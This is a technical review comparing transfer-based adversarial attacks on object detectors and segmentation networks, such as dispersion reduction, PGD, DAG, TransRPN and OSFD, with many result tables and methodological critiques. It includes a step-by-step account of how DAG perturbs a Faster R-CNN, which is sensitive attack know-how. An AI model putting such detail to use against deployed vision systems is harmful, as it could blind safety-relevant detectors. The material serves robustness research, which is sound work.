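The supplement does not contain the missing clean scores either, so the last row instead gives the best score each network kept on COCO under any of the published attacks, including weaker variants and a smaller budget. Attacks seldom improve a score, so the clean score was almost certainly at least this high, and losses calculated from this substitute are minimums. Faster R-CNN lost at least 64% of its score to short PGD and at least 91% to dispersion reduction with 100 steps. The corresponding minimums are 29% and 58% for YOLOv3, 28% and 67% for DeepLabv3, and 31% and 66% for the FCN.

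The supplement gives Lu and colleagues' results on 5,000 ImageNet images, where every clean score is 100 by construction. Short PGD perturbations made on VGG-16 lowered the score to 31.6 for YOLOv3 and 6.4 for Faster R-CNN. The attack therefore hurts Faster R-CNN more, and the gap between the two detectors on COCO is not just a difference in clean scores. These images favour the attacker, though, because Lu and colleagues kept only correctly classified photographs, and ImageNet photographs tend to show one prominent object.

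The detectors follow the same order on VOC images. Perturbations crafted on VGG-16 with dispersion reduction left YOLOv3 at 38.2 mAP and Faster R-CNN at 2.8, compared with 54.8 and 14.2 for short PGD. DeepLabv3 scored 21.8 mIoU under dispersion reduction and 42.6 under short PGD, and the FCN scored 14.4 and 29.1.

The choice of surrogate mattered about as much as the choice of attack. Under PGD with 100 steps, Faster R-CNN scored 4.9 mAP on COCO when the surrogate was VGG-16, 8.2 with ResNet-152 and 18.2 with Inception-v3. Under dispersion reduction, the scores were 2.5, 2.3 and 8.3. The Faster R-CNN has a ResNet-50 backbone, so backbone similarity can't explain why VGG-16 lowered the score more than ResNet-152 did under PGD. The Inception-v3 results are harder to compare because its attacked images were 299 pixels a side, while those for the other two surrogates were 224. The larger images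 had 78% more pixels, which may have made small objects easier to find.

Dispersion reduction, which targets a middle layer, has less of an advantage over PGD when the budget is smaller and the perturbation is harder to see. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and 20 steps of size 1, PGD left YOLOv3 at 33.5 mAP and dispersion reduction left it at 21.2 at a budget of 16/255. At 8/255, the scores were 37.3 and 31.5. On DeepLabv3, the gap shrank from 17 points to under 8. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate at 8/255, PGD did slightly more damage to YOLOv3 than dispersion reduction (40.1 against 41.1 mAP).

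Lu and colleagues also tested restricted versions of the attack. Flattening only the 20% of features with the highest values was much weaker, leaving Faster R-CNN at 18.1 mAP, compared with 2.9 for the full attack with the same short steps. Perturbing only a box half as high and half as wide as the image, placed over the strongest features, still reduced Faster R-CNN to 3.2 mAP. This is hard to understand, because three quarters of the image stayed clean and a detector should still find the objects there. Lu and colleagues offer no explanation, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

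They also sent 100 ImageNet images to Google's commercial object detector, again scoring it against its own clean output. The detector scored 32.9 out of 100 under dispersion reduction from VGG-16, 42.6 under momentum, and 36.5 under momentum with input diversity. Building the perturbations required no queries to the detector, so keeping a model's weights secret does not by itself protect it. The ranking of the attacks is less certain, because the sample is small and dispersion reduction used a different optimizer from the other two.

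### How much of the gain comes from longer optimization

Dispersion reduction looks strongest when compared with PGD at its usual settings. Faster R-CNN scores 9.7 under that PGD attack and 2.5 under dispersion reduction, a further drop of 7.2 points. But PGD with 100 steps of size 4 lowers the score to 4.9, which achieves two thirds of that drop without targeting a middle layer.

The results are similar when averaged over all three surrogates, five detectors and two datasets. PGD reduces mAP to 31.5 with the short settings and 20.7 with the long ones, and dispersion reduction reduces it to 12.8. The number of steps accounts for 10.8 of the 18.7 points between short PGD and dispersion reduction.

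This split depends on which change one makes first. Dispersion reduction with only 20 steps of size 1 already leaves Faster R-CNN at 2.9 mAP, and longer optimization adds almost nothing. Targeting the middle layer therefore makes the attack much faster, but plain PGD can recover a good part of that advantage if run for more steps. On YOLOv3, PGD with momentum and 100 steps recovers all of it, leaving 19.0 mAP, slightly less than dispersion reduction's 19.8.

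Dispersion reduction's published margin over the best competing attack is also too large. Lu and colleagues report an average of 12.8 mAP for dispersion reduction and 16.7 for TI-DIM, a difference of 3.9 points. But the 16.7 averages both step settings of TI-DIM, while the 12.8 comes only from the long setting of 100 steps. With the long setting alone, TI-DIM averages 14.7, and the margin shrinks to 1.9 points. For the segmentation networks, the same correction reduces the margin over momentum with input diversity from 5.9 mIoU points to 3.3. Dispersion reduction is still ahead on average, but anyone using it as a benchmark should run the older attacks for 100 steps too.

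Adding surrogates made little difference here. Attacking all three classifiers together left Faster R-CNN at 2.5 mAP and YOLOv3 at 19.2, compared with 2.5 and 19.8 for VGG-16 alone.

### A feature attack with clean scores

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018), in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*, attacked the same layer of VGG-16 a little earlier, and they did print clean scores. Their attack does not favour flat or spread-out features. It maximizes the distance between the features of the attacked image and those of the original:

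maximize ‖ *f*ₖ(*x*′) − *f*ₖ(*x*) ‖₂ within the budget.

At the start *x*′ equals *x*, so the distance is zero and gives no useful direction. The attack therefore first adds random noise, then runs for up to 100 steps.

On the COCO validation set, RetinaNet fell from a clean mAP of 53.78 (at an IoU threshold of 0.5) to 22.75 at a budget of 8/255 and to 5.16 at 16/255, relative drops of 58% and 90%. The segmentation target was SegNet-Basic, a small network, tested on 233 images from the driving dataset CamVid. Its share of correctly labelled pixels fell from 79.70% to 52.48% and 32.59%, relative drops of 34% and 59%. Errors on small classes have little effect on pixel accuracy, so the mIoU may have fallen further.

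Common image processing gave RetinaNet limited protection. Saving the attacked images as JPEG files at quality 75 lowered the score at 8/255 slightly further, to 20.73. Strong smoothing (total variation minimization, which removes fine variation and keeps edges) raised the score to 32.21, but it also lowered the score on clean images by 11 points. At 16/255, smoothing recovered only 4.4 points.

These results show that a classifier's features can serve as a surrogate for a detector. They don't show that attacking features works better than attacking the classifier's output, because Naseer and colleagues ran no output-loss attack on RetinaNet. In transfer between classifiers, success depends heavily on the feature objective. Wang and colleagues tested many attacks on intermediate features with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. One older method fooled Inception-v3 on 33.4% of images, fewer than the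 plain momentum attack did, while the method that did best on average fooled it on 84.8%.

### Why the 2018 test found nothing

Gurbaxani and Mishra made perturbations on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, then tested them on Faster R-CNN and RetinaNet, both with ResNet-50 backbones, and on Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone. They saw no difference between the outputs on clean and attacked images, and concluded that adversarial examples were not yet a real-world threat.

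The choice of attacks explains much of the result. Two of the three were targeted, meaning they aimed for one chosen wrong label, which was "tennis ball" for at least one of them. Targeted perturbations transfer poorly even between classifiers. In tests by Wang and colleagues, a 300-step targeted attack on ResNet-50 made VGG-16 give the chosen label on 22.8% of images, while a ten-step momentum attack made it give some wrong label on 57.9%. The example that Gurbaxani and Mishra print also shows poor transfer. ResNet-50 labels the attacked dog a tennis ball with 76% confidence, but VGG-16 still labels it a golden retriever.

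Of the three attacks, only DeepFool is untargeted. DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both search for a very small change that alters the label, so they do not need to use up a perturbation budget, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss long after the label has changed. A change that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary is unlikely to cross another network's.

The other targeted attack takes a single gradient step with a budget of 0.3, but the paper gives no unit. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that would be about 77/255, nearly five times what Lu and colleagues allowed. If they run from 0 to 255, it would be about a third of one colour step, which would disappear when the image is saved.

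Gurbaxani and Mishra argue that a detector crops each object before classifying it, which destroys the adversarial pattern. In their test on a classifier, removing one row of pixels lowered the confidence in "tennis ball" from 76% to 50%, and a slightly larger crop brought back a dog label. But Faster R-CNN crops its regions from the feature grid, not the image, and RetinaNet doesn't crop at all, so cropping can't protect either of them in this way. Resizing might, since enlarging the image also brought back a dog label in the classifier test.

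The evidence is also weak. For detection and instance segmentation, the paper shows example pictures but reports no mAP. Unchanged predictions on a few pictures are compatible with a moderate drop in mAP over a thousand. The observation about targeted and minimal perturbations is still useful, and it does not contradict the large losses under untargeted attacks that use the full budget.

### Classifier surrogates and current detectors

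Classifier attacks have become much stronger since these detector tests. OPS, the strongest in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, combines many image transformations with random perturbations when computing the gradient. Perturbations crafted with OPS on a ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 on 98.7% of images and a vision transformer on 90.6%, compared with 17.7% and 7.5% for the plain iterative attack. The benchmark attacked only classifiers, so the fivefold gain on Inception-v3 may not carry over to detectors. Still, results from 2019 are a poor guide to what a classifier surrogate can do today.

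Most work from 2025 and 2026 on newer victim models studies related questions. Some papers run attacks designed for vision-transformer classifiers on DETR. *Bridging the Task Gap* (2025) studies transfer between CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and a detector and a segmentation network built from CLIP. Its perturbations target several tasks at once, so the results don't show how much damage perturbations made on a classifier alone would do.

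*The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) comes closer, testing patches made on classifiers against recent YOLO versions. A patch is a small, conspicuous picture placed over part of the image. Its pixels can take any value, so no perturbation budget applies. The ten patches came from an earlier dataset and had been optimized on the classifiers AlexNet, ResNet-18 and SqueezeNet. Kumar and Agarwal pasted them into COCO validation images, then added ordinary image noise. The last two columns of the table are differences in mAP points.

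| Detector | Clean mAP | With patch | With patch and noise | Loss from patch | Further loss with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 36.88 | 33.62 | 20.89 | 3.26 | 12.73 |
| YOLOv8 | 36.69 | 33.41 | 15.87 | 3.28 | 17.54 |
| YOLOv9 | 51.87 | 47.49 | 34.70 | 4.38 | 12.79 |
| YOLOv10 | 38.22 | 35.20 | 19.35 | 3.02 | 15.85 |
| YOLOv11 | 45.66 | 41.51 | 25.54 | 4.15 | 15.97 |

Kumar and Agarwal conclude that the combination of patch and noise transfers from classification to detection. Together, the patch and noise remove 57% of YOLOv8's score and 44% of YOLOv11's. But the patch alone removes only 9% from each, and 74% to 84% of the total loss on every detector appears only when the noise is added.

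Some of the patch's 9% loss may come from hiding whatever lies under it rather than from its pattern. A plain grey square of the same size would also lower the score by a few points. The relative loss is nearly the same for all five detectors, between 7.9% and 9.1%, as one would expect if covering objects caused most of it. The same patches had very uneven effects on classifiers, lowering the accuracy of VGG-16 from 78.30% to 46.45% but that of a vision transformer only from 85.10% to 82.68%.

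The experiment also needs a control for noise, because the table has no row for noise without a patch. If the two effects add up, noise alone would leave YOLOv8 at 36.69 − 17.54 = 19.15 mAP and YOLOv11 at 29.69. Noise makes the patch more harmful only if the measured scores are higher than these, while lower scores would mean that the two effects overlap. Until someone tests the detectors on noisy images without patches and on images with blank patches, the experiment supports at most a 9% loss from classifier-made patches on current YOLO detectors.

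## Comparing with attacks built on detectors

A detector gives an attacker information that a classifier does not. Its loss has separate terms for missing boxes, misplaced boxes and wrong labels, and its outputs show where the objects are. It also accepts a street photograph at full size. An attacker who has the detector's weights can use these advantages to reduce its score almost to zero, but much of the benefit can disappear when the attacker tries the same perturbation on a different detector. In several tests, perturbations that disturbed a detector's features transferred far better than perturbations aimed at its boxes and labels.

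### Dense Adversary Generation, step by step

Xie and colleagues called their attack Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), and many later papers use it as a baseline. DAG treats detection as many classification problems to attack at once. On a Faster R-CNN it works as follows:

1. Collect the targets. These are the region proposals that overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.1 and give that object's class a confidence above 0.1.
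2. Assign each target a wrong label. For each image, DAG draws a random permutation of the classes that leaves no class in place. If "dog" maps to "train", every dog proposal in that image gets the adversarial label "train".
3. Compute the loss, which DAG tries to make small:

   *L* = Σ [ *f*(*t*, *l*) − *f*(*t*, *l*′) ].

The sum runs over the targets *t*, and *f* is the network's raw score for the correct label *l* or the adversarial label *l*′. A proposal that scores 8 for "dog" and 1 for "train" adds 7.
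4. Find the active targets, whose highest score still belongs to the correct class. Only these contribute to the gradient.
5. Change the image along the gradient, scaling the change so that the most altered colour value moves by 0.5 out of 255.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until no target is active, or for at most 150 iterations.

The active set shrinks as the attack proceeds because DAG drops proposals that the network already misclassifies. A proposal becomes active again if a later step restores its correct label. The attack took an average of 47 steps on a Faster R-CNN with ZFNet, an early and fairly small backbone, and 41 on one with VGG-16.

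The choice of proposals in the first step matters because the perturbation also changes which boxes the network proposes. If DAG attacks only the 300 or so proposals that survive the usual non-maximum suppression, the network may propose slightly different boxes on the attacked image and classify them correctly. Xie and colleagues therefore raised the suppression threshold from an IoU of 0.70 to 0.90, which leaves about 3,000 proposals to pick targets from. Most plausible boxes then lie within a few pixels of an attacked one, and the misclassification usually carries over to them. In their tests, the detector's score fell as the threshold rose, though the attack also took more steps.

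### How far DAG transfers

The table gives mAP on the 4,952 VOC 2007 test images. The first four victims are Faster R-CNN detectors with the backbone shown, trained on VOC 2007 alone ("07") or on VOC 2007 and 2012 ("07+12"). R-FCN is a related two-stage detector.

| Perturbation from | ZFNet 07 | ZFNet 07+12 | VGG-16 07 | VGG-16 07+12 | R-FCN, ResNet-50 | R-FCN, ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
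| None | 58.70 | 61.07 | 69.14 | 72.07 | 76.40 | 78.06 |
| ZFNet 07 | 3.61 | 22.15 | 66.01 | 69.47 | 74.01 | 75.87 |
| ZFNet 07+12 | 13.14 | 1.95 | 64.61 | 68.17 | 72.29 | 74.68 |
| VGG-16 07 | 56.41 | 59.31 | 5.92 | 48.05 | 72.84 | 74.79 |
| VGG-16 07+12 | 56.09 | 58.58 | 31.84 | 3.36 | 70.55 | 72.78 |

The ZFNet 07 perturbation lowers its own detector's score by 94%. It lowers the score by 64% when the same architecture is trained on more data, but by less than 5% on the VGG-16 version. The ZFNet and VGG-16 detectors share the Faster R-CNN design, so access to a detector's proposals and class scores did little to help the perturbation transfer in this case.

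These figures understate what a detector surrogate can do, because DAG's perturbations are very small. DAG stops once every target is misclassified, much as DeepFool stops when a classifier's label changes. Xie and colleagues report an average perturbation of 0.0024 for ZFNet 07, measured as the root mean square of the change per pixel on a colour scale from 0 to 1. Changing every colour value by 16/255 would give 0.109, about 45 times as much. Any difference in transfer between DAG and a classifier attack that uses the largest perturbation allowed therefore mostly reflects perturbation size.

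In the table, perturbations from surrogates with more training data transferred better to every other detector. They were also about 13% larger, so size may explain at least part of the difference.

### From region proposals to features

*Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduced RAP, which attacks the region proposal network instead of the final labels. One loss term lowers the confidence of good proposals, and another pushes their predicted position and size corrections towards an absurd value of 100,000. That target is so distant that the second term's gradient is large enough to leave the first with almost no effect. The attack limits visibility with a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels, which allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 brightness levels out of 255. On 3,000 COCO images, at an IoU threshold of 0.5, perturbations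 from a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN reduced that detector's mAP from 59.2 to 5.1 and a ResNet-50 version's from 59.5 to 47.9. The best single surrogate reduced R-FCN's mAP from 60.1 to 52.0, a drop of 13%, while random noise left it at 59.9.

*TransRPN* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2021) describes the successor, which keeps the region proposal network as the surrogate but ignores its outputs. The attack lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked features at three layers, so that the feature vectors point in different directions. It adds momentum and runs for at most 20 steps of size 1, with a budget of 15/255. The paper also tests the older output losses under the same conditions. The table gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 on 1,000 COCO images, with a VGG-16 proposal network as the surrogate.

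| Loss | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 58 | 42 | 40 |
| Confidence of proposals | 36 | 39 | 34 |
| Shape of proposals | 22 | 36 | 27 |
| Features | 2 | 16 | 5 |
| Features and confidence | 8 | 27 | 15 |

All three output and feature losses reduced the surrogate's own detector to 2 mAP or less, so their white-box strength doesn't explain the difference. Adding the confidence loss to the feature loss made transfer worse, probably because part of the gradient then depends on details of the surrogate's output layers that other detectors don't share.

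Li and colleagues also made one of the few direct comparisons with a classifier attack. They ran the published code for dispersion reduction on the same nine detectors, using 224 by 224 pixel images. This attack lowered the scores of the four Faster R-CNN detectors by 32% to 45% and those of the five SSD and YOLO detectors by 58% to 67%. TransRPN lowered the Faster R-CNN scores by 89% to 100% and the SSD and YOLO scores by 79% to 86%.

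This comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of the detector surrogate. Dispersion reduction left the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN at 17 mAP here, but Lu and colleagues got a detector of that type down to 2.5 with the same attack and a budget of 16/255. The comparison doesn't specify the classifier or the budget. It also lacks the most useful control, which would be to apply the TransRPN loss to an ordinary ImageNet VGG-16. The closest substitute is the feature attack that Naseer and colleagues crafted on an ImageNet VGG-16, which cut RetinaNet's score by 90% at 16/255. That is close to what TransRPN achieved, so the choice of loss may matter more than whether the surrogate has learned to detect objects.

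### Generators, relevance maps and object-aware distortion

UEA (Unified and Efficient Adversary) trains a separate network to generate perturbations, so attacking a new image takes one pass through that network and no gradient steps. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection*, Wei, Liang and colleagues (2018) trained this generator on 5,011 VOC images with DAG's class loss and a feature loss. The feature loss pulls two middle layers of a VGG-16 Faster R-CNN towards fixed random values, mainly where region proposals overlap. Both DAG and UEA reduced that detector from 70 to 5 mAP. On an SSD detector with the same backbone, DAG reduced mAP from 68 to 64, while UEA reduced it to 20. UEA took 0.01 seconds per image and DAG took 9.3. But the perturbations were probably far from equal in size, and some of UEA's better transfer may come from using stronger ones.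 A later comparison by Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, lists a largest change on Faster R-CNN of 0.343 (about 87/255) for UEA and 0.024 (about 6/255) for DAG.

RAD (Relevance Attack on Detectors) targets a detector's relevance map, which shows how much each part of the image contributed to its prediction. *Relevance Attack on Detectors* (2020) argues that the attack should transfer because well-trained detectors with different designs rely on much the same parts of an object, so their relevance maps look alike. A perturbation that scatters the surrogate's map should then disturb the victim's map too. In the paper's examples, the attacked maps no longer focus on the objects, and the detectors miss the objects or report false ones.

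OSFD (Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion) weakens the features on an object and strengthens those beside it. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, maximize

Σ ( *F*(*T*(*x*′)) − 3 · *F*(*x*) )²,

where *F* gives the backbone's features and *T* randomly rotates, resizes and blurs the attacked image *x*′. Suppose a feature on a car has the value 2. The formula compares it with 3 × 2 = 6, and the way to get further from 6 is to go down. Just outside the car, the clean feature is near 0, but a small rotation may move a feature of value 1 there. The way to get further from 0 is to go up. The detector then tends to miss the car and draw boxes around its edges.

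OSFD depends heavily on its random transformations. With a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN as the surrogate, removing them raised the average mAP of seven other detectors from 3.9 to 19.5. These tests used 2,000 VOC images, a perturbation budget of only 5/255 and 200 steps. But in the TransRPN tests, random resizing weakened the feature attack. Those attacks ran for only 20 steps, which may be too few to find a perturbation that works under many transformations.

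### Perturbations made on YOLOv8

The attack in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) raises a detector's whole training loss but changes only pixels inside its predicted boxes. It uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, and stops at a chosen level of distortion or success instead of using a fixed pixel budget. The table gives mAP on COCO for perturbations made on the smallest and largest versions of YOLOv8.

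| Victim | Clean | From YOLOv8n (smallest) | From YOLOv8x (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8m | 36.98 | 25.19 | 5.47 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.90 | 13.57 | 5.32 |
| RetinaNet | 22.90 | 10.69 | 3.58 |
| Detector with Swin-T backbone | 32.47 | 17.22 | 8.57 |

Perturbations from YOLOv8x cut these victims' scores by 74% to 85%, compared with 32% to 53% for those from YOLOv8n. Pham and colleagues conclude that larger models yield perturbations that generalize better. But their measurements show that the attack also adds more noise when the surrogate is larger, which suggests a simpler explanation. For one picture, the distortion measure was 0.0004 for YOLOv8n and 0.0564 for YOLOv8x. The measure grows roughly with the square of the noise, so the YOLOv8x perturbation was about twelve times as strong. A fair test would limit every surrogate to the same amount of noise and include random noise of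 equal size as a control.

The scores also count only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.5, so a perturbation can remove a correct box from the score just by lowering its confidence from 0.55 to 0.45. Perturbations from YOLOv8n removed 26% of YOLOv8x's score on COCO but 98% on VOC, a difference that needs an explanation before anyone relies on the result.

Pham and colleagues also report that DAG and UEA work well on one-stage detectors and worse on two-stage ones. In the original tests, both attacks nearly eliminated the accuracy of the two-stage Faster R-CNN but did less damage to the one-stage SSD, so the columns in Pham and colleagues' comparison are evidently swapped.

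### Surrogate and white-box attacks on two transformers

Two recent papers compare a classifier attack, several detector attacks and white-box attacks in one table. Yahn and colleagues compiled most of it, and Jayasundara and colleagues reprinted it with their own attack added. GALD, the classifier attack, uses vision transformers as surrogates. The next five attacks use detectors as surrogates, and the newest of them, GHFD, disturbs features at several levels. The white-box attacks are AFOG and the one by Jayasundara and colleagues, which corrupts the victim model's attention. The relative drops are calculated from assumed clean scores of 42.1 for DETR-R50 and 56.8 for DINO-Swin-L.

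| Attack | Surrogate | Budget | Steps | DETR-R50 mAP (relative drop) | DINO-Swin-L mAP (relative drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GALD | classifier | 16/255 | 10 | 20.6 (51%) | – |
| DAG | detector | 16/255 | 50 | 28.6 (32%) | 50.7 (11%) |
| UEA | detector | 16/255 | 50 | 28.5 (32%) | 50.7 (11%) |
| RAP | detector | 16/255 | 50 | 24.7 (41%) | 49.5 (13%) |
| RAD | detector | 16/255 | 10 | 27.2 (35%) | 47.2 (17%) |
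| GHFD | detector | 16/255 | 50 | 12.7 (70%) | 42.3 (26%) |
| AFOG | the victim | 8/255 | 10 | 4.1 (90%) | 7.3 (87%) |
| Jayasundara and colleagues | the victim | 8/255 | 10 | 0.97 (98%) | 1.44 (97%) |

At face value, a classifier-surrogate attack outperforms four of the five detector attacks on DETR-R50, and a white-box attack with half the budget outperforms all of them. The gap between surrogate and white-box attacks is large enough to hold despite many differences in method, but the ranking among the surrogate attacks is much less certain.

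Both papers also list GARSDC as a surrogate attack that leaves DETR-R50 at 6.0. That result doesn't measure transfer alone, because GARSDC only starts from a transferred perturbation, according to *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* (2022). Yahn and colleagues say the full attack takes more than 3,000 iterations, and their own text groups it with the attacks that use the victim.

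### Do the copied scores share a protocol?

The scores above for DAG, UEA and RAP cannot come from the original papers, which all appeared before DETR. The setting "16/255, 50 steps" also doesn't match any of the three attacks as published, because DAG has no fixed pixel budget, RAP limits the signal-to-noise ratio and runs for up to 210 steps, and UEA's generator takes no attack steps. Yahn and colleagues took these three rows, along with RAD and GHFD, from the 2024 paper that introduced GHFD. All five attacks were therefore probably tested on the same images and victim models, although RAD had only ten steps. The DAG, UEA and RAP rows are best read as results for adapted versions of the attacks, run by researchers who were proposing a competing attack.

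GALD's score comes from a different paper, so its lead over DAG, UEA, RAP and RAD is weak evidence. Its surrogates also resemble the victim more closely, since vision transformers and DETR both use attention. Yahn and colleagues describe UEA, RAD and GHFD as attacks made on Faster R-CNN. GALD's lead could come from the surrogate's architecture, the attack's loss or the test conditions, and the table isn't enough to separate their effects.

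It is also uncertain which detector produced the copied rows in the DINO-Swin-L column. Yahn and colleagues label the column only "Swin", and many detectors use a Swin backbone. Jayasundara and colleagues relabel it DINO-Swin-L, which fits the white-box results, but neither table gives the clean score of the detector behind the copied rows. If that score was 52 rather than 56.8, DAG reduced it by 2.5% rather than 11%.

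The two white-box rows are easier to compare. Both attacks used 5,000 COCO images, a budget of 8/255 and ten steps. The papers also report the same clean scores, though one describes the images as test-dev and the other as validation. The scores under attack may still overstate the danger to a system that resizes its input, since resizing undid most of AFOG's damage to DETR in the benchmark by Winter and colleagues.

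### Stronger transfer than the table shows

Ding and colleagues reduced DETR from 62.3 to 0.4 mAP with OSFD perturbations crafted on a ResNet-101 Faster R-CNN. The surrogate rows, apart from GHFD, suggest that DETR keeps about half its score or more unless the attacker has its weights. Those rows used a budget more than three times as large. A Mask R-CNN with a Swin backbone fell from 65.6 to 7.7 under the OSFD attack, a relative drop of 88%. DETR still fell to 11.1 when the surrogate was YOLOv3, whose backbone is not a ResNet.

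OSFD's special loss accounts for only part of this damage. Ding and colleagues also ran TOG, which raises the detector's ordinary training loss, and added momentum and input diversity. Crafted on the same Faster R-CNN, these perturbations reduced DETR's score to 5.8, a relative drop of 91%. Attacks that use output losses can therefore transfer well if they include momentum, input diversity and enough steps. The VOC images and the particular detector weights may have made the test easier than one on COCO, but they are unlikely to explain the whole difference from DAG's 32%.

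Other recent results agree. Jayasundara and colleagues made perturbations on a DINO detector with a ResNet-50 backbone and tested them on DETR-R50. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and ten steps, the attack reduced DETR-R50 to 12.35 mAP, about the same as GHFD with twice the budget. *AugTrans* (Pandey, Mi and colleagues, 2026) rotates and resizes the image around its objects and adds noise during the attack. Its transferred perturbations reduced DETR-R50 to 2.8 mAP and YOLOv5s from 32.6 to 2.06. Boxes predicted by a detector worked as well as true ones (1.93), so an attacker doesn't need annotated images.

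The number of steps needs tuning for each attack. *A Large-scale Multiple-objective Method for Black-box Attack against Object Detection* found that perturbations crafted on Faster R-CNN transferred best after about 20 steps and then began to overfit. Ding and colleagues, however, used 200 steps with heavy random transformations.

### When a classifier surrogate is enough

A classifier surrogate is enough to show that a detector is vulnerable. If a perturbation from VGG-16 lowers the detector's score by 90% and a shuffled version of it barely changes the score, a better surrogate would add little to that finding. Classifier attacks also reasonably model an attacker who knows only that the victim processes images. They take little compute and don't need bounding boxes.

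A small drop in a detector's score under a classifier attack is weak evidence that the detector is safe. Detectors trained on COCO are as easy to download as ImageNet classifiers, so a realistic attacker can use either. The classifier attack GALD lowered DETR-R50's score by 51%, while in another test the detector attack OSFD lowered a DETR's score by 99% after transfer. Classifier attacks can also misrank detectors by robustness. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the Faster R-CNN detectors looked safer than the SSD and YOLO detectors under dispersion reduction, but TransRPN reversed the order.

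A tester can measure how much a classifier surrogate misses by running the same feature attack on an ImageNet classifier and on a public detector with the same backbone, using equal budgets and steps. The difference in results is what detection training adds to the surrogate. Anyone testing their own system has its weights and should also run a white-box attack, because a failed transfer may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match.

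## Checking whether surrogate and victim share a backbone

Perturbations usually transfer better from a surrogate that shares the victim's backbone than from one that does the same task with a different backbone. Xie and colleagues found this in 2017, when they computed DAG perturbations on two detectors and two segmentation networks and tested each perturbation on all four. The table gives mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks, on 687 VOC images.

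| Perturbation from | Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | Segmentation, AlexNet | Segmentation, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.83 | 68.88 | 35.73 | 54.87 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet | 5.14 | 66.63 | 31.74 | 51.94 |
| Faster R-CNN, VGG-16 | 54.96 | 7.17 | 34.53 | 43.06 |
| Segmentation, AlexNet | 55.61 | 68.62 | 4.04 | 54.08 |
| Segmentation, VGG-16 | 55.24 | 56.33 | 33.99 | 4.10 |

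Perturbations crafted on the VGG-16 segmentation network lowered the VGG-16 detector's score by 18%, while those crafted on the other detector lowered it by only 3%. In the reverse direction, perturbations crafted on the VGG-16 detector lowered the VGG-16 segmentation network's score by 22%, while those crafted on the AlexNet segmentation network lowered it by 1%. Perturbation size can't explain this, because the VGG-16 detector produced the smallest perturbations of the four networks.

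A similar architecture is a less reliable substitute for a shared backbone. ZFNet is a modified AlexNet, and perturbations crafted on the ZFNet detector did more damage to the AlexNet segmentation network (11%) than those crafted on the VGG-16 segmentation network (5%). But perturbations crafted on the AlexNet network did only 2% damage to the ZFNet detector, less than those crafted on either VGG-16 network.

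### Eleven networks on driving images

Chen and colleagues wanted to detect attacks by comparing the outputs of two tasks. They attacked six detectors and five instance segmentation networks, all fine-tuned on the driving dataset BDD100k, using 1,000 of its validation images. Their perturbations, made with 40 PGD steps at 16/255, were much stronger than DAG's.

The table gives every mAP score, with surrogates in rows and victims in columns. F stands for Faster R-CNN, R for RetinaNet, M for Mask R-CNN, G for GCNet and M2F for Mask2Former; the last three are instance segmentation networks. The numbers 50 and 101 are ResNet depths, and Swin (here Swin-T) and PVT are transformer backbones.

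| Perturbation from | F-50 | F-101 | F-Swin | R-50 | R-101 | R-PVT | M-50 | M-101 | G-50 | G-101 | M2F-Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 28.7 | 29.2 | 29.8 | 19.8 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 20.7 | 21.0 |
| F-50 | 0.18 | 7.5 | 17.0 | 2.2 | 7.7 | 12.8 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 4.2 | 9.4 |
| F-101 | 5.7 | 0.17 | 16.5 | 4.4 | 2.2 | 13.0 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 2.0 | 9.1 |
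| F-Swin | 18.4 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 17.9 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 10.7 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| R-50 | 0.34 | 3.2 | 11.5 | 0.01 | 2.63 | 7.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.62 | 2.6 | 7.3 |
| R-101 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 0.02 | 8.9 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 7.8 |
| R-PVT | 11.8 | 13.0 | 14.8 | 10.2 | 11.9 | 0.04 | 7.1 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| M-50 | 8.8 | 14.5 | 20.7 | 7.1 | 14.0 | 18.2 | 0.01 | 4.4 | 0.73 | 4.4 | 9.7 |
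| M-101 | 9.2 | 6.4 | 18.6 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 15.0 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.3 | 7.9 |
| G-50 | 8.8 | 14.1 | 20.7 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 17.8 | 0.5 | 4.2 | 0.01 | 4.1 | 10.1 |
| G-101 | 10.0 | 8.06 | 19.0 | 8.9 | 7.1 | 15.0 | 2.2 | 0.72 | 2.1 | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| M2F-Swin | 24.7 | 25.0 | 22.4 | 23.1 | 24.3 | 24.8 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 13.2 | 2.8 |

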